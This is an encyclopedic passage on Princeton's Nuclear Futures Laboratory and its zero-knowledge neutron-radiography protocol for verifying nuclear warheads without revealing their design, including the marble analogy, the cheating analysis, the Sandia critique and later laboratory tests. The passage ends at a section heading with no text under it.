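# Alexander Glaser's Nuclear Futures Laboratory and zero-knowledge warhead verification at Princeton

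## The problem of inspecting a warhead without learning its design

Zero-knowledge warhead verification lets an inspector confirm that an object matches a genuine nuclear warhead while learning nothing about the warhead's design. Alexander Glaser, a physicist at Princeton University, developed it with the computer scientist Boaz Barak and the fusion physicist Robert Goldston. They set out the idea in July 2012, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, and published a fuller version in *Nature* in 2014. Glaser's group, the Nuclear Futures Laboratory, has worked on it ever since.

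No treaty has needed such a method so far, because past treaties limited things that are much easier to see than warheads.

### Why treaties counted missiles and bombers

Nuclear agreements between the United States and Russia have limited deployed strategic weapons, which are long-range weapons ready for use. These weapons sit in missile silos, on submarines or with bombers, all of which are large, distinctive and hard to hide. Inspectors could therefore count the carriers and attribute an agreed number of warheads to each, without having to confirm that any particular object was a real warhead.

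New START, the last of these treaties, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic weapons. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's *Physicists developing novel technique that could facilitate nuclear disarmament* (2014) reports that each country had more than 4,000 other weapons that the treaty did not cover. These were strategic warheads in storage and tactical weapons, which are not carried by long-range systems. Neither kind sits in a silo or submarine that would reveal its presence. President Obama said in March 2012 that the United States would seek talks with Russia on reducing both.

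A treaty that capped all warheads would send inspectors to sites where warheads are stored or await dismantlement. "What we really want to do is count warheads," Glaser said in 2014. But the inspectors would see only closed containers and have only the owner's word for what was inside. A state that wanted to cheat could hand over fakes and keep the real weapons, or remove some of the plutonium first. A few hidden warheads would matter more as the number left in the world fell.

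New START expired in 2026 without a successor. Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the United States is not negotiating a replacement with Russia or China. The presidents of the three countries met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised only a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation.

### What the two sides need

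An inspection has two parties. The host is the state that owns the warheads and wants to keep their design secret. The inspector needs to be convinced that the items are what the host declares them to be.

These needs conflict because the radiation that identifies a warhead also carries information about its materials and shape. A good image of the plutonium inside would settle the inspector's doubts but reveal secret design information. The host wants to keep that information from its rival and from other states, which could use leaked design data to build their own weapons.

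In arms control, certification is the host's assurance that the measuring equipment leaks no secrets, and authentication is the inspector's assurance that the equipment is genuine and reports true measurements. Authentication is necessary even when the two sides have designed the equipment together, because it will most likely stay with the host between inspections, giving the host time to tamper with it.

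### Attributes and templates

Engineers have tried two ways of deciding whether an object is a warhead. One is the attribute test, in which the two sides agree on a few properties that any warhead should have and check for them. AVNG, a Russian-built system for such tests, grew out of the Trilateral Initiative, a project of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency that ran from 1996 to 2002. *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, by Yan and Glaser, reports that AVNG checked that plutonium was present, that it weighed more than 2 kilograms, and that its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapon-grade material.

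Once the threshold of an attribute test is public, the host knows which kinds of cheating will pass. If a warhead contained 4 kilograms of plutonium, the host could remove almost half and still pass a 2-kilogram test. A plain lump of the right plutonium would pass too. Attribute tests also cannot tell one type of warhead from another. Their practical advantage is that the two sides can check the instrument on unclassified material and need not store secret data for later comparison.

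Template matching tests whether an item is the same as a reference item that the inspector already accepts as genuine. The instrument records a complex fingerprint of the reference item, usually from its radiation, and compares every other item's fingerprint with it. This detects missing material even when an item meets an attribute threshold, and it can distinguish warhead types. In one blind experiment, an instrument from Oak Ridge National Laboratory correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and weapon components.

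Template matching requires someone to guard the fingerprint between inspections, because the fingerprint is secret. A more fundamental problem is that the method depends on the reference item, often called the "golden warhead," being real. If it is a fake, every matching fake will pass. Yan and Glaser suggest choosing it at random from the warheads on deployed missiles. This is sensible because a state has little reason to arm its own missiles with fakes, but the inspector must also be sure that nobody swaps the chosen warhead on its way to the test.

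Yan and Glaser report a broad consensus that templates suit a treaty with many items of the same type and are harder to cheat. The Princeton project uses templates. "You just need to know that one warhead is good," Glaser said in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013).

### Why a sealed box is hard to trust

Both methods require a person or a machine to examine secret data. The usual solution has been an information barrier, a device that measures the data but shows the inspector only a pass or a fail, for example with a green or red light.

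This would be enough if both sides trusted the box, but someone has to build it and someone has to hold it last before the inspection. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) write in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that people who work on such projects usually conclude that the host will in effect supply the box. That makes certification fairly simple but authentication extremely difficult, because the inspector has to believe a green light on a machine that the host provided, inside the host's facility, perhaps after checking it with the host's tools.

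If the inspector supplies the box instead, the host must trust a foreign machine to examine a warhead. Even a single pass/fail light can leak information, because a dishonest inspector could design the box so that its sequence of passes and fails reveals something the host never agreed to disclose.

Modern electronics make all of this worse. In a paper for the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), Philippe, Glaser and three colleagues reviewed the ways a host could plant a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a circuit. Some can be countered. For example, swapping circuits during shipping should fail if the inspector picks one circuit out of ten at random and takes the other nine apart. Changes made during manufacture are much harder to find, because a manufacturer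 can alter the dopants, the impurities that control how a transistor behaves, while the visible wiring still matches the blueprint. Such a change might also do nothing until the conditions of a real inspection trigger it.

The inspector generally cannot examine the box afterward either, because by then it has handled classified data. This is probably the worst restriction, since the inspection itself is when cheating would be useful.

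Philippe and colleagues sketched a possible solution, a single-use barrier that the inspector supplies and the host operates inside an enclosure that blocks radio signals. The host commits to the result, keeps the barrier, can take it apart, and releases the result only when satisfied that the barrier had not been rigged. Still, the researchers suspected that certifying and authenticating one barrier at the same time "may be an elusive goal."

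Glaser (2024) made a stronger claim in *Research Statement*, writing that after thirty-five years of research, nobody had demonstrated a viable inspection system with an information barrier. Several prototypes have worked, however. Yan and Glaser's review mentions a Sandia system that reliably identified weapons and components at the Pantex plant in Texas, and a 2009 demonstration of AVNG on several kilograms of plutonium before Russian and American observers. But nobody has built a device that a suspicious host and a suspicious inspector would both accept for use on real warheads. Glaser's group has kept trying, and has built its own information barriers.

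### Proving something without explaining it

The alternative came from cryptography, where the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the zero-knowledge proof in the 1980s. This procedure convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A proof normally also shows why the statement is true. For example, writing 91 = 7 × 13 proves that 91 is not a prime number, but it also reveals the factors. A zero-knowledge proof relies on interaction between the two parties and on random choices, so the verifier can be almost, but never completely, certain that the statement is true.

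Any proof system needs completeness, meaning that a true claim passes with high probability, and soundness, meaning that a false claim fails with high probability even if the prover cheats. In warhead inspection, completeness protects an honest host from false accusation, and soundness protects the inspector from a spoof, which is a false or altered item that the host presents as genuine.

A zero-knowledge proof must also leak nothing, and Philippe and colleagues gave this a precise meaning for physical objects. Let *X* be the secret property of the object and *Y* what the inspector observes. *Y* varies from one run to the next, because measurements are noisy and the procedure includes random choices. The proof is perfectly zero-knowledge if, for any two secrets *X* and *X′* that both satisfy the claim, the observations have the same probability distribution:

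*Y* | *X* = *Y* | *X′*

If two quite different warhead designs each match their own reference items, the inspector's readings should look the same for both. Real objects from the same blueprint always differ a little, so Philippe and colleagues use a weaker standard for them, in which the two distributions of readings need only be statistically indistinguishable.

Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that, by this definition, a perfectly trustworthy information barrier would also give a zero-knowledge proof. Unlike an information barrier, which collects the secret information and then hides it, the Princeton approach tries never to collect it.

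### Alice's marbles

The 2012 paper by Glaser and colleagues explains the principle with marbles, which stand for the counts in a radiation detector. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number.

Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine of the ten pairs and counts the marbles in each bucket. If the two buckets agree in all nine pairs, he can be fairly confident that they agree in the tenth, although he doesn't know how many marbles are in it. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair. Bob counts the marbles in both buckets and accepts the proof only if the totals are equal.

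Suppose each bag holds 60 marbles and each of the last two buckets already holds 734,152. Bob counts 734,212 in both, so he knows the bags hold the same number. He can't work out that the number is 60 because he has never seen the 734,152 he would have to subtract.

Suppose Alice is lying, and the bags hold 60 and 57. To make the totals agree, she needs a pair in which one bucket starts with three extra marbles, and Bob must leave that pair uncounted. The chance of this is one in ten. Preparing more mismatched pairs does not help her, because Bob would be sure to count at least one of them. If they repeat the procedure five times with fresh buckets, her chance of escaping detection every time falls to one in 100,000.

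Alice has to draw her random number from a wide range, because a narrow one would give Bob information about the bag's contents. Say a bag can hold anything from 0 to 100 marbles, and Alice draws her number evenly from 0 to 999,999. Any total between 100 and 999,999 is then equally likely whatever the bag contains, so Bob learns nothing from it. Only totals outside those limits can reveal anything, and they occur once in 10,000 draws. Alice can make them as rare as she likes by drawing from a wider range.

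The mathematics guarantees secrecy only if the host tells the truth and follows the procedure. If she cheats and Bob catches her in the final count, he also learns that the totals differ by three, which is information about the bags.

### Glaser, his laboratory and a lunch

Glaser earned a doctorate in physics at the Technical University of Darmstadt in 2005 and joined Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security the same year. Frank von Hippel, a particle physicist, and Harold Feiveson, who had worked on the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the State Department, started the program in 1974 to do technical research to support nuclear arms control. Glaser has directed it with the physicist Zia Mian since 2016, according to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA's Program on Science and Global Security celebrates 50 years* (2025).

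The laboratory is the technical side of this work. It was probably working under its name by 2012 and got its formal place in the Department of Mechanical and Aerospace Engineering in 2016, but none of the documents cited here gives a founding date. The 2012 paper names Princeton's "Nuclearfutures Laboratory" as a partner in the project, and papers from 2014 and 2015 list the Nuclear Futures Laboratory as Glaser's affiliation. Glaser stated in 2024 that the laboratory was established in the department in 2016. A CV of February 2025, Princeton University's *Alexander Glaser*, lists "establishing a new university laboratory" under the years 2009 to 2016, when Glaser was an assistant professor. The program's website now presents its projects, including the zero-knowledge one, under the heading *The Lab*.

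Glaser came across the zero-knowledge idea by chance, at a lunch hosted by David Dobkin, a computer scientist who was dean of the Princeton faculty until 2014. Glaser mentioned that he was interested in verifying warheads without learning anything about them. As Glaser told the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, Dobkin replied, "We call this a zero-knowledge proof in computer science." Glaser went home and began to read. If The Simons Foundation's *Princeton and PPPL Share in $25 Million Nuclear Disarmament Research Project* is right that the research began in 2011 with a seed grant from the foundation, the lunch must have taken place by then.

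The reading led to Barak, a cryptography expert at Microsoft Research who had taught at Princeton and worked on zero-knowledge proofs. In Knies's *Fighting Nuclear Proliferation with Cryptography*, Barak describes helping to devise the protocol and analyzing its security mathematically. The project also needed something to serve as the marbles. Glaser had taught a class for three years with Goldston, a former director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, and told him that they needed neutrons. Goldston answered that the laboratory already had 14-million-electronvolt neutrons.

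## How the 2014 protocol works and what it can prove

In the warhead protocol, neutrons replace Alice's marbles and detectors replace her buckets. A source sends neutrons through a closed container to a grid of detectors. Dense parts of the warhead stop or deflect more neutrons, so the detectors behind them count fewer. Together the counts make a radiograph, an image formed by particles that pass through an object. A warhead's radiograph is secret, so before the inspection the host adds counts to the detectors, with more where the warhead lets fewer neutrons through. If the inspected item matches the reference item, every detector ends up at about the same total and no image appears.

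The protocol uses bubble detectors, which are tubes of gel holding tiny droplets of superheated liquid. When a neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet expands into a bubble that stays in the gel and can be counted later. The tubes contain no electronics, so the host has no circuit to hide a Trojan in. After a successful test the tubes contain no secrets, so the inspector can examine them. Inspectors are generally not allowed to do this with an information barrier.

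In the 2012 version, Glaser and colleagues gave the detectors for both items identical random starting values and kept only three binary digits of each count, so totals wrapped around from 7 to 0. Each set of readings looked random by itself, and the inspector compared the two sets with each other instead of with an agreed number. That design relied on a hypothetical detector. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, replaced it with bubble detectors, which were already on sale.

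### The inspection, step by step

The 2013 paper laid out the procedure, and Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, refined it. An inspection would go like this:

1. The inspector picks one or more reference items at a site where the host deploys its weapons. The host declares the other items, which it says are identical. All of them travel in sealed containers to the place of the test.
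2. The two sides agree on Nmax, the number of bubbles that a detector should show at the end if the item matches. A natural choice is the number it would show with nothing in the beam.
3. The inspector announces which way the containers should face and where the detectors should stand.
4. The host prepares the detectors in private. It knows its own warhead, so it can work out from measurements or simulations how many bubbles to expect at each position. It then exposes each detector to neutrons to make up the difference between that number and Nmax. These bubbles are the preload, and an opaque cover hides them.
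5. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which item.
6. Neutrons with an energy of 14 million electronvolts (MeV) pass through each item. Both sides monitor the source with their own instruments, to be sure that every item receives the agreed dose.
7. The two sides count the bubbles and apply a statistical test that they chose beforehand. The inspector can also pick some detectors for a further check, in which pressure turns the bubbles back into droplets and a new exposure shows whether the detectors really respond to neutrons.

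### One detector, and why its preload must be noisy

For example, if the two sides set Nmax at 5,000 and the reference item lets through enough neutrons to make 2,000 bubbles in a detector, the host preloads that detector with 3,000. A matching item adds about 2,000, bringing the total to about 5,000.

The total will rarely be exactly 5,000, because neutrons strike droplets at random. Such counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average, so the standard deviation is the square root of 5,000, or about 71. Most matching items will give a total within 71 of the target. If the host presents a spoof that lets through enough neutrons for 2,300 bubbles, the total will be about 5,300, which is 4.2 standard deviations too high. A matching item would miss by that much only about twice in 100,000 readings.

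Random variation in the readings could also reveal the secret count. Suppose the host put exactly 3,000 bubbles in the detector every time. The totals would still average 5,000, but only the 2,000 bubbles from the inspection would vary, so the variance would be 2,000 instead of 5,000. An inspector could work out the secret count from the spread of the readings. About 200 readings would be enough to estimate it to within roughly 10 percent.

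The host avoids this by making the preload random too. It exposes the detector to a dose that produces 3,000 bubbles on average and lets chance decide the exact number. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is itself a Poisson count, so:

Poisson(3,000) + Poisson(2,000) = Poisson(5,000)

A different warhead might let through 3,500 and need a preload of 1,500. Its totals would have the same average and the same spread, as perfect zero knowledge requires. Philippe and colleagues point out that the inspector could have drawn numbers from this distribution without any inspection, and so learns nothing from seeing them. The argument assumes that nobody can tell a preloaded bubble from a new one and that the equipment is accurate, which only experiments can establish.

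### Why the inspector assigns the detectors

A dishonest host could prepare a preload to fit its spoof. In the example above, a preload of 2,700 bubbles would bring the spoof to 5,000, the same total the reference item reaches with the usual 3,000, so both would pass.

This cheat works only if each set of detectors ends up with the item it was made for. The host can't ensure that, because the inspector assigns the sets after the host has prepared them. If the inspector swaps them, the detectors show about 5,300 for the spoof and about 4,700 for the reference item. With two sets, the host has a 1 in 2 chance of escaping detection in each round. The chance of escaping five rounds is 1 in 32, so the inspector catches the cheat about 97% of the time, assuming that a mismatch always shows.

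The host might try a compromise and preload every detector with 2,850. The spoof would then show 5,150 and the reference item 4,850, each about 2.1 standard deviations off, which could pass as chance. Repeating the measurement would expose this too, because the discrepancy grows to 6.7 standard deviations over ten measurements.

Testing many items together is quicker than repeating a test on two. In 2015, Philippe and colleagues gave the example of 25 items and one reference item, tested with 26 sets of detectors. If one of the 25 is a fake, the host escapes detection only if the inspector happens to choose the one set prepared for the fake, so a single round detects the cheating 96% of the time.

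The 2016 paper turned this into a general limit. Let *n* be the number of items, including the reference item, and let *b* be the highest probability that a mismatch passes the test. A cheating host does best to prepare exactly as many false preloads as it has spoofs, since any other number guarantees a mismatch somewhere. It then has to hope that every false preload lands on a spoof. With ten items and five spoofs, only one of 252 possible arrangements does this. With one spoof, or with nine, it is one in ten. The host's best chance of a lucky assignment is therefore 1/*n*, and if it is unlucky it can still hope that the mismatch passes:

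probability of evasion ≤ 1/*n* + *b*(1 − 1/*n*)

For *n* = 10 and *b* = 0.1, this gives 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. Philippe and colleagues thought this might be enough to deter a host. A second independent round would cut the limit to less than 4%. The limit is the same for nine fakes as for one, so a host that had decided to cheat might as well fake everything except the reference item.

The formula is only as reliable as the value of *b*. Philippe and colleagues assume that for every spoof there is some orientation and neutron energy at which it would probably fail, and the limit holds only if the inspector tests the items under those conditions. An inspector who doesn't know what kind of spoof to expect may have to try several orientations and energies.

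As with the marbles, a host caught cheating also reveals some of its secrets. Glaser considered this a deterrent in itself. "I may get away with it once, but over time it will fail," he told Davinroy for a 2015 American Physical Society article, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*.

### What the simulations found

How often a mismatch passes depends on the physics. Glaser, Barak and Goldston studied this with computer simulations for their 2014 *Nature* paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, and reported that the method could distinguish altered objects from intact ones very well.

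Glaser and his colleagues simulated the British Test Object, which weapons scientists use to calibrate imaging systems. It is about 19 centimeters across and consists of concentric rings of polystyrene, tungsten, aluminum, graphite and steel. It contains 7.75 kilograms of tungsten, a dense metal, but no nuclear material.

Glaser and Goldston (2015) showed the main cases in a talk at Los Alamos, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, which has the same title as the paper. In one, they replaced the tungsten rings with lead rings and set Nmax at 5,000. In another, they cut a 543-gram piece, or 7% of the tungsten, out of the outer tungsten ring. According to Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, the method should reveal both removal and replacement, even with fairly small doses of neutrons.

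Two related papers give error rates. In 2013, Glaser and colleagues simulated the lead rings with Nmax at only 1,000. Their most effective test compared the average squared deviation from Nmax with the value expected from chance. They set the threshold so that 5% of valid items would fail and need a second test. With 60 to 65 detectors, fewer than 1% of the spoofs passed. Because this test ignores the detectors' positions, the host could shuffle the detectors before the inspector sees the counts, so the inspector would not learn where any small difference lay.

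Small substitutions are much harder to catch. In their 2014 paper for the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, Philippe, Glaser and three colleagues estimated that replacing 7% of the tungsten with lead might require an Nmax of 32,000 for a 95% chance of detection. Raising Nmax helps because random noise grows only with the square root of the count. A spoof that changes a reading by 6% of Nmax shifts it by 1.9 standard deviations when Nmax is 1,000, by 4.2 when it is 5,000 and by 10.7 when it is 32,000. A small patch of lead changes the readings by much less than 6%, and only in a few detectors. The parties could reach a high total by exposing several detectors in turn and adding their counts.

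These results are encouraging but come from an idealized setting. The 2013 simulation, for example, left out neutrons that bounce off the room's walls. The test object also cannot show how well the method distinguishes nuclear materials from one another, which matters more in a real inspection than telling tungsten from lead.

Images made with fast neutrons alone cannot distinguish between isotopes, which are forms of an element with different numbers of neutrons. A host could therefore replace weapon-grade plutonium with less valuable reactor-grade plutonium of the same shape. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, considered this the weak point of the original design. They were developing a rival method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that detects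 isotopes directly, but the Princeton researchers also recognized the problem. The Princeton team had planned from the start to put more detectors at the sides to pick up neutrons from fission as well as scattered ones.

The 2014 workshop paper explains how this would help. Replacing uranium-235 with uranium-238 roughly halves the rate of fission that 14 MeV neutrons cause. Reactor-grade plutonium emits many more neutrons on its own, and the side detectors could record them with the source switched off. In their talk, Glaser and Goldston added a second measurement with slower neutrons, of about 300,000 electronvolts. These are too slow to trigger the chosen detectors, so the bubbles would come from the faster neutrons that fission releases inside the item. The complete method is therefore more demanding than the single image in the main simulations.

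### Whether it is really a zero-knowledge proof

In September 2014, specialists in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control met at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, to examine the *Nature* paper. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that the method was closer to template matching than to a zero-knowledge proof as cryptographers use the term. The preload is the inverse of a measurement of the reference item, so the inspector in effect checks each item against a hidden template.

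The panel also thought that the analogy with cryptography soon fails. In a cryptographic proof, one wrong answer exposes a liar, whereas a physical test sometimes fails an honest host or passes a dishonest one. A computer can repeat a challenge in seconds, but a neutron measurement might take tens of minutes to hours, and the panel doubted that inspectors could make many more than tens of measurements per object. A cryptographic zero-knowledge proof also convinces only the verifier who takes part, because outsiders may suspect that the two parties invented the record. In arms control, other countries may want to be sure that the host and the inspector did not invent theirs.

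Part of this disagreement is about the name. Glaser and colleagues had always described their method as a form of template matching, which can be done without revealing anything. The cryptographers Fisch, Freund and Naor (2014) worked out a formal theory of physical zero-knowledge proofs in *Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties*. In their theory, the prover's advantage is access to the object instead of knowledge of a secret.

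Fisch and colleagues noted that the 2012 proposal lacked a rigorous security analysis and that its marble procedure leaked a little information through the rare totals at the ends of the range. To fix the leak, they had Alice prepare a second pair of buckets for each random number, with a fixed number of extra marbles in both. She uses whichever pair will bring the total into an agreed range. Every total in that range is equally likely whatever the bags contain, so the total no longer leaks information.

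The panel's criticism therefore doesn't refute the claim to secrecy, at least for an honest host with ideal equipment. Vavrek and colleagues, who were promoting a competing method, also called the Princeton protocol "essentially zero-knowledge." The panel's point about repetition is a stronger objection. Twenty rounds would reduce a cheat's chances to about one in a million, but while a computer can run that many rounds easily, they could take days with a neutron source. Testing many items in each round helps, as the 2016 formula shows.

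The panel was more enthusiastic about the inspector's late choice of detectors, which it considered the part most like cryptography. Inspectors could use the same technique with other kinds of detectors, and doing so would reduce the need to authenticate the equipment.

### Where the reference warhead comes from

The more serious objection is that a successful test shows only that the items are alike. Marleau and colleagues observed that every item the host had declared could be an empty container. If the host preloaded the detectors for an empty container, all the detectors would show Nmax. The inspector couldn't tell from the readings, because the procedure gives the same result for an empty box as for any warhead design. The panel saw no solution except to include a warhead that the inspector already accepts as real.

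This protocol needs such a warhead more often than other template methods do. A system that stores a fingerprint can use the real warhead once and then rely on the record. The Princeton protocol requires the reference item itself at every inspection, as Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues stressed in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a conference version of their review. If the two sides kept using the same item, they would have to guard it for as long as inspections continued.

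To solve this, Glaser and colleagues propose taking reference items from deployed missiles, as Yan and Glaser also suggested. The panel replied that a host might put a fake on a missile so that it would be chosen as a reference item. Picking several warheads at random makes that much harder. If the host has put fakes on a tenth of its missiles and the inspector picks three, the chance that all three are fakes is about one in a thousand, and a mixture of real and fake warheads would fail the comparison. To have a good chance of success, the host would have to put fakes on most of its missiles and so disarm itself.

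In the plan Goldston (2024) described in *Zero-Knowlege Protocol for Nuclear Verification of Arms Reduction Treaties*, the inspector selects some warheads from the deployed stock and the host selects others from storage. The test has to show that they are all identical, and all of them then go to dismantlement. If the inspector selects different warheads each time, nobody has to guard a single reference item for years, but the host has to give up deployed weapons at every inspection.

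This is a reasonable answer to the empty-container objection, but it depends on the chain of custody, meaning the seals, monitoring and records used to show that nobody has swapped an item. The inspector can't look inside the container to check for a swap, and the test can't be relied on to detect one, because a substituted reference item would match any fakes made to the same design.

In their 2016 paper, Philippe and colleagues assume that the two sides have already agreed on how to maintain custody and monitor the site. Vavrek and colleagues, whose own method also needs a reference warhead, consider this an open question and expect a full solution to require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

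## Laboratory tests and later verification research at Princeton

In 2016, Philippe and colleagues tested whether real bubble detectors add up neutrons as reliably as the protocol requires, something simulations cannot show. They ran the tests at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory with detectors developed by Francesco d'Errico of the University of Pisa and Yale.

### A test with metal cubes

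A set of two-inch aluminum and steel cubes represented the reference warhead. The researchers put the cubes under an aluminum hood, which stood in for a warhead's container, and sent a flat beam of 14 MeV neutrons through them to a row of seven detectors. They used ten radiographs of the cubes to work out how large each detector's preload had to be. They then produced the preloads by exposing the detectors to the beam with nothing in the way.

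The software counts bubbles from photographs, in which bubbles hide one another as a detector fills up. The researchers therefore kept each run to about 120 bubbles, corrected the counts for hidden ones, and added ten runs together to reach an Nmax of 1,191.

To judge a result, the researchers squared the difference between each detector's count and Nmax, then divided it by the variance expected from chance. The sum over the seven detectors, *T*, should be about 7 for a matching item. *P* is the probability that a matching item would produce a *T* at least that high by chance.

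| Item under the hood | *T* | *P* |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference item | 6.6 | 0.474 |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | 453.4 | less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added or removed | 132.7 and 87.8 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ or less |
| One aluminum cube in place of a steel one | 17.9 | 0.013 |

The matching item passed easily, and three of the four spoofs failed by a wide margin. The remaining spoof was borderline. A matching item would score that badly about once in 77 tests, so this spoof would fail at the 5% threshold that Glaser and colleagues used in their 2013 simulations but pass at a 1% threshold. Philippe and colleagues suggested a tighter criterion or repeated tests for such results.

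Some of the difficulty came from noise that a real inspection could reduce. In the ideal protocol, the variance of each total equals Nmax, which was 1,191 here. The expected variance in the experiment was 2,964 because the researchers used only ten runs each to calibrate the detectors and radiograph the reference item, and errors from those runs carried over into the results. Longer preparation would make a subtle substitution easier to detect. It would also improve secrecy, because the extra noise from the reference radiograph depends on the secret counts.

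The measured variance for the matching item was 2,646, reasonably close to the prediction. Philippe and colleagues concluded that the result was consistent with an inspector learning nothing. The measurement is good evidence against a large leak, but a test of one matching item cannot rule out a small leak that would build up over many inspections.

The experiment showed that preloading works with real detectors. It used no nuclear material, and the researchers examined the items from only one angle and with one neutron energy. They did not test how well the method would detect an altered plutonium or uranium component.

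### Excalibur and images in two dimensions

The group then built a more versatile neutron source, Excalibur. *Characterizing the Experiment for Calibration with Uranium (Excalibur) Neutron Source* (Jeon, Gilson and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a commercial neutron generator inside a steel cylinder 32 inches across. Plastic containing boron surrounds the steel and absorbs stray neutrons.

Excalibur has two modes, and the researchers can switch between them in less than an hour. For radiographs, they open a channel through the steel so that 14 MeV neutrons travel straight to the object. In the other mode, they close the channel, and collisions in the steel slow the neutrons. Measurements showed that 89% of the neutrons then had energies below 0.8 MeV.

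The 2016 detectors recorded only a single line across the object. In *Solving the Rubik's Cube* (2023), Jeon, Gilbert and colleagues reported two-dimensional images from 16 detectors in a four-by-four grid. Their test object was a four-inch cube of one-inch blocks, with eight steel blocks in the middle and polyethylene around them. They replaced some of the steel with aluminum or polyethylene to see how the counts changed.

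The overall counts agreed reasonably well with simulations, and the researchers could see general trends. They still needed higher counts and better calibration of the detectors against one another. These early results show that two-dimensional images are possible, but not how often the system would catch a spoof.

Much finer images may be possible without more detectors. In *Superheated Droplet Detector Response to the Source System for Zero-Knowledge Verification*, Jeon, Gilson and colleagues (2022) laid bubble-detector tubes across the beam, behind an object whose ability to block neutrons changed sharply at one point. The density of bubbles along the tube jumped at the same point, which indicated a resolution of a few millimeters. The group also tried replacing the bubble detectors with photographic film behind a scintillator, a material that glows when radiation strikes it, but the signal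 was low.

### The search for fission neutrons

The group also had to detect neutrons released by fission to tell isotopes apart. Excalibur's slow mode allows the second measurement that Glaser and Goldston proposed in 2015. The neutrons produced in this mode can split uranium-235, but most have too little energy to split uranium-238 or to register in a detector that responds only above 1 MeV.

This works only if few fast neutrons escape from Excalibur in its slow mode. In the 2022 tests, the drop in bubble counts between the two modes was roughly as large as the calculations had predicted.

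In the next step, described in *Fissile Isotope Detection as a Complement to Zero Knowledge Neutron Radiography*, Jeon, Gilson and colleagues (2024) aimed the neutrons at depleted uranium, stainless steel, aluminum, lead and polyethylene. They placed an electronic neutron detector to the side of the beam, behind steel bars that shielded it from the source. Depleted uranium gave the highest signal at the energies of fission neutrons, which agreed well with simulations.

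This shows that the equipment can tell uranium from ordinary materials, but not that it can tell one isotope from another, because depleted uranium consists almost entirely of uranium-238. The researchers needed enriched uranium to test that. They planned to use metal blocks in which 16% of the uranium was uranium-235, still far below the roughly 90% typical of weapon-grade uranium.

It is unclear whether these tests have taken place. In July 2024, Glaser expected to be able to use enriched uranium late that year, but in March 2025 Jeon and colleagues still described the fissile-material experiments as planned. Princeton University lists an April 2026 paper by Jeon, Glaser and others, *Optimizing a detection system for fissile material in nuclear disarmament verification*, but the title doesn't indicate whether the paper includes measurements on enriched uranium. Jeon, who led the experiments,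 finished a doctorate in May 2025 and moved to the fusion company Thea Energy, according to Princeton University's *Jihye Jeon* page.

### How an imperfect measurement leaks secrets

The totals hide the preload only if they are uniform. Any other pattern reveals part of it. Marleau and colleagues, the Sandia panel that reviewed the protocol in 2014, warned that this could happen even when both sides are honest.

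If the item is slightly to one side of the position the host assumed when preparing the preload, every internal boundary appears as an edge, with too many counts on one side and too few on the other. The panel worried that bubble detectors could record such edges even within a single tube. The 2022 test at Excalibur supports this worry, since it resolved detail of a few millimeters inside a tube. Fine resolution helps an inspector look for small changes, but it also leaves the host with more information to protect.

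A wrong neutron dose is just as revealing. If Nmax is 5,000 and the source delivers 10% too few neutrons, a detector that should have gained 2,000 bubbles gains 1,800, for a total of 4,800. Another that should have gained 3,500 gains 3,150, for a total of 4,650. The shortfalls of 200 and 350 are each a tenth of the secret count, so an inspector who knows the size of the error can estimate the radiograph. If the source fails altogether, the detectors show only the preload.

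Smaller errors add up if the inspector can keep the counts. A bias of 50 bubbles in 5,000 is only 0.7 standard deviations in one measurement but 7 over 100 measurements.

The panel also expected inspectors to want proof that the equipment rejects false items. A rejection produces a result that isn't flat, which would expose some of the preload. The host could demonstrate a rejection with unclassified objects, as the 2016 experiment did, but this would not test the preload used for the warhead.

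The panel's main remedy was to pool the pixels by shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, as Glaser and colleagues had suggested in 2013. Shuffling would remove the outlines, but the panel was not sure that this would be enough, because the spread of the totals might still reveal information. If the source failed completely, for example, the shuffled detectors would still show how many had large preloads.

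To guard against a wrong dose, the panel suggested either monitoring the source with a separate detector or letting the host check a sample of the results before the inspector sees them. The second option, however, would let the host hide a failed test by withholding results, which would make the inspector's random choice of detectors much less valuable.

Philippe and colleagues also assume in their 2016 paper that the inspector sees only the bubble counts and cannot measure the radioactivity that neutrons induce in the detectors. This radioactivity fades with time, so measuring it could presumably help to distinguish the preload neutrons from those of the inspection.

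### Comparing items in real time

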